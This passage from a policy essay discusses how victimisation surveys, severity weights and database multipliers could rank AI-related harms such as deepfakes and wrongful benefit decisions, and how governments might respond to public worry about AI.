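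| Wrongful benefit decisions | 0.1% | 50,000 | 30 | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |

Fraud has by far the most victims, but after weighting it ranks last and deepfakes rank first. If the weight for deepfakes falls from 20 to 8, deepfakes rank last and wrongful benefit decisions rank first.

The exact weight matters less than which thresholds it crosses. Deepfakes come first at any weight above 15, second between 10 and 15, and last below 10. Two people who choose weights of 18 and 40 disagree about how bad deepfakes are but agree on the ranking. Publishing the thresholds would show officials which disagreements they need to settle.

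Survey error can also change the ranking. A sample of 10,000 would include only about 20 victims of deepfakes, so random error alone could plausibly put their weighted total between about 1.1 and 2.9 million. At the bottom of that range, deepfakes would rank below wrongful benefit decisions even if everyone accepted a weight of 20.

The harm with the largest total isn't necessarily the best one to spend money on, because some harms are easier to prevent than others. If £10 million could prevent 5 percent of the deepfake harm, it would remove 100,000 units, but if it could prevent 20 percent of the harm from wrongful benefit decisions, it would remove 300,000. A survey can measure the size of each problem, but governments need trials to find out how much of it they can prevent.

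### Correcting the incident databases

Surveys are slow and expensive, while incident databases add new cases all the time. A survey could therefore be used to work out how many cases each entry in a database represents:

multiplier = survey estimate / number of recorded victims

Suppose that in the year of the survey a database recorded 50 victims of sexual deepfakes and 5 people who had wrongly lost benefits. With the survey estimates above, the multipliers would be 2,000 and 10,000. If the database recorded 60 deepfake victims the next year, analysts could estimate a total of 120,000 without waiting for another survey.

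Each type of harm needs its own multiplier. A single multiplier for both harms would be 150,000 / 55, or about 2,700, and would imply about 14,000 wrongful benefit decisions instead of 50,000. The database also has to record how many people each entry affected, because a survey counts victims and one entry may cover thousands of them.

The multiplier method works only while the share of cases that is recorded stays the same. In British fraud figures for the year to June 2026, for example, the survey's estimate rose by 11 percent, from 4.1 to 4.5 million. Direct reports from the public to the national reporting service rose by 15 percent, so a multiplier from the previous year would have given 4.7 million, quite close to the survey's estimate. But reports from the banking body UK Finance rose by 79 percent, mainly because it had worked more closely with its members. A multiplier based on those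 reports would have given 7.3 million. Without the new survey, an analyst couldn't have been sure which estimate to believe.

Recorded cases can also fall when the harm doesn't. The share of Australian malware victims who made an official report fell from 9.5 percent in 2024 to 7.0 percent in 2025, but Voce and Morgan found no significant change in the share of people who had experienced malware. Anyone estimating malware by applying a fixed multiplier to official reports would have found a fall of about a quarter.

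A multiplier cannot estimate a type of harm that the database has never recorded, because any multiple of zero is zero. A survey also cannot correct the records of very rare or fatal harms. ONS prefers police figures for homicide, and for robbery, where the survey finds too few victims. In the year to June 2026, the survey estimated 54,000 robberies, fewer than the 57,193 robberies of personal property that the police recorded. These figures would give a multiplier below one, which makes little sense even though police figures cover some people whom the survey leaves out, such as children and tourists. For deaths linked to AI, governments would do better to improve the incident records.

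### Matching the response to worry and victimisation

A survey that measured both worry and victimisation would also help governments choose a type of response. The table gives a starting point for each combination.

| | Many victims | Few victims found |
|---|---|---|
| High worry | Protection, such as safer products, enforcement and refunds | Information about how common and how serious the harm is |
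| Low worry | Awareness campaigns, along with protection | A search for hidden harm |

Warr imagines a dial that officials could use to turn fear of crime up or down. If they turn it down while the danger is real, people stop taking precautions and more of them get hurt. If they turn it up too far, people restrict their lives needlessly. He concludes that governments should try to bring perceived risk into line with actual risk, and leave it alone where the two match. Raising perceived risk means deliberately frightening people, which he thinks is justified where they underestimate a danger, as in campaigns against smoking.

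Warr recommends giving people context about harms they overestimate. A news report of a murder could add that fewer than 1 in 10,000 residents are killed each year and that the number is no higher than usual. A report on blackmail with a faked video could give the share of people who had experienced it in the past year. People may also overestimate how serious a typical case is. Many associate burglary with violence, although burglars usually come when nobody is home. A campaign about AI fraud could tell people how often banks return the money, as long as this didn't make them careless.

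Warr also insists on testing messages before using them, because a badly written one can cause more harm than the risk it describes. For instance, a leaflet listing the signs of a deepfake might convince readers that any video without those signs is real.

Telling people that a harm is rare won't reassure everyone who worries about it. Some people distrust AI companies or fear future systems, and a low victimisation rate doesn't address those concerns. The rate may also be low only because worried people are protecting themselves. Officials should therefore find out why people are worried before trying to reassure them.

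When both worry and victimisation are low, the harm may be rare, or victims may not know about it. Governments can't audit every AI system to find out which, but they could start with systems that make important decisions about many people without explaining them, such as software that screens job applicants or benefit claims.

### Worry as a target in itself

Governments could also try to reduce worry directly, whatever the level of harm. England's National Reassurance Policing Programme came close to this between 2003 and 2005. Officers patrolled on foot where residents would see them, asked which local problems made people feel unsafe, and dealt with those problems together with residents and councils.

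A Home Office evaluation published in 2006 compared six trial areas with similar areas elsewhere. Over a year, the share of residents who thought their local police were doing a good job rose by 15 percentage points in the trial areas and by 3 in the others. Residents of the trial areas also became less likely to think crime was rising, and fewer said they had been victims.

The trials are encouraging, but they don't show that a government can safely reduce worry without reducing harm. Victimisation also fell, and officers tackled real problems instead of just telling residents they were safe. The trials covered only six areas, and a later evaluation found little sign of the same benefits in the early stages of the national programme that followed.

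If the only target is to reduce worry, officials could be tempted to rely on publicity. Warr raises a similar concern that cleaning up a dangerous neighbourhood may make visitors feel safe when they aren't, and he suggests increasing law enforcement at the same time. Similarly, a government "safe AI" label on a chatbot that sometimes gives dangerous medical advice could reduce worry and increase the number of people harmed. Governments should therefore track both worry and victimisation, and count a fall in worry as a success only if victimisation hasn't risen.

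### The cost of avoiding useful technology

Worry can be bad for people even if they never suffer the harm they fear. Voce and colleagues cite research showing that fear of online crime made people more likely to avoid banking, shopping and socialising online, but didn't lead them to protect themselves more. If people overestimate the risks of AI, they may likewise give up tools that would help them.

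Suppose 5 million adults avoid AI tools that would each save them an hour a month. Together they lose 60 million hours a year. If avoiding the tools protects 1 percent of them from a fraud that would take 20 hours to sort out, it saves 1 million hours. On these invented figures, avoidance loses far more time than it saves, although the comparison leaves out stolen money and distress.

Avoidance isn't always a mistake, though AI companies have an interest in describing all reluctance to use their products as irrational fear. A parent who keeps a child away from a companion chatbot may lose very little, and someone who doesn't use an AI assistant may find it useless. A survey could separate these cases by asking whether people had stopped or avoided using a particular tool because they feared harm, what they did instead, and what they lost as a result.

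### Objections to setting priorities by survey

Surveys undercount harms that people don't notice. If governments ranked harms by survey results alone, they might spend too much on scams and too little on biased software. In the example above, suppose only half of the people who wrongly lost benefits realised the decision was wrong. The true number would then be 100,000, and the weighted total would rise from 1.5 to 3.0 million, ahead of deepfakes. The best remedy is to combine the survey with audits and official records. Where neither exists, a published ranking should mark the harm as unmeasured, because readers may take a blank or a low figure to mean the harm is rare.

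In *Inventing Fear of Crime* (2007), the criminologist Murray Lee argued that surveys helped to create the fear they were meant to measure. In his account, once researchers had published figures on fear of crime, politicians began to address voters as frightened people, and voters learned to think of themselves that way. Their fear then justified more surveys and tougher policies. A regular official figure for "fear of AI" could have the same effect.

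Lee's account is plausible as history but hard to test, because fear may have grown for other reasons. Pollsters already ask about worry over AI, so cancelling an official survey wouldn't end the cycle and would only remove the victimisation figures that could put the worry in proportion. Researchers could reduce the danger by asking about recent episodes of worry and by always publishing worry figures alongside the matching figures for harm. They could also test Lee's claim on a small scale by leaving the worry questions out for a random half of the sample, then interviewing everyone again a year later to see whether the questions had made people more worried.

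Weighting harms by severity can make a political choice look like a technical one. A minister who wanted to play down deepfakes could ask for a low weight and then present the ranking as science. But using a simple count is also a choice, because it gives every case the same weight. Governments would be more honest if they published the number of victims and the weights separately, and showed how the ranking changes when courts, victims or the public set the weights.

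The method can't reliably rank catastrophes that have never happened, whatever the weights, because their rank would depend on a probability that nobody can measure. If one death is weighted at 5,000, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of killing all 50 million adults counts for 250 million units, more than 50 times the total for the three harms in the table. If the chance is one in a billion, the catastrophe counts for only 250 units and ranks below all three.

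Governments could budget for catastrophic risks separately from everyday harms. A regulator with ten investigators might assign three to the most capable models and use survey results only to divide the other seven among everyday harms. Any split is partly arbitrary, and the regulator would need to review it as the evidence changed. But it would keep the regulator from moving all its investigators to everyday harms after a year without a disaster, or to catastrophic risks after a frightening forecast.
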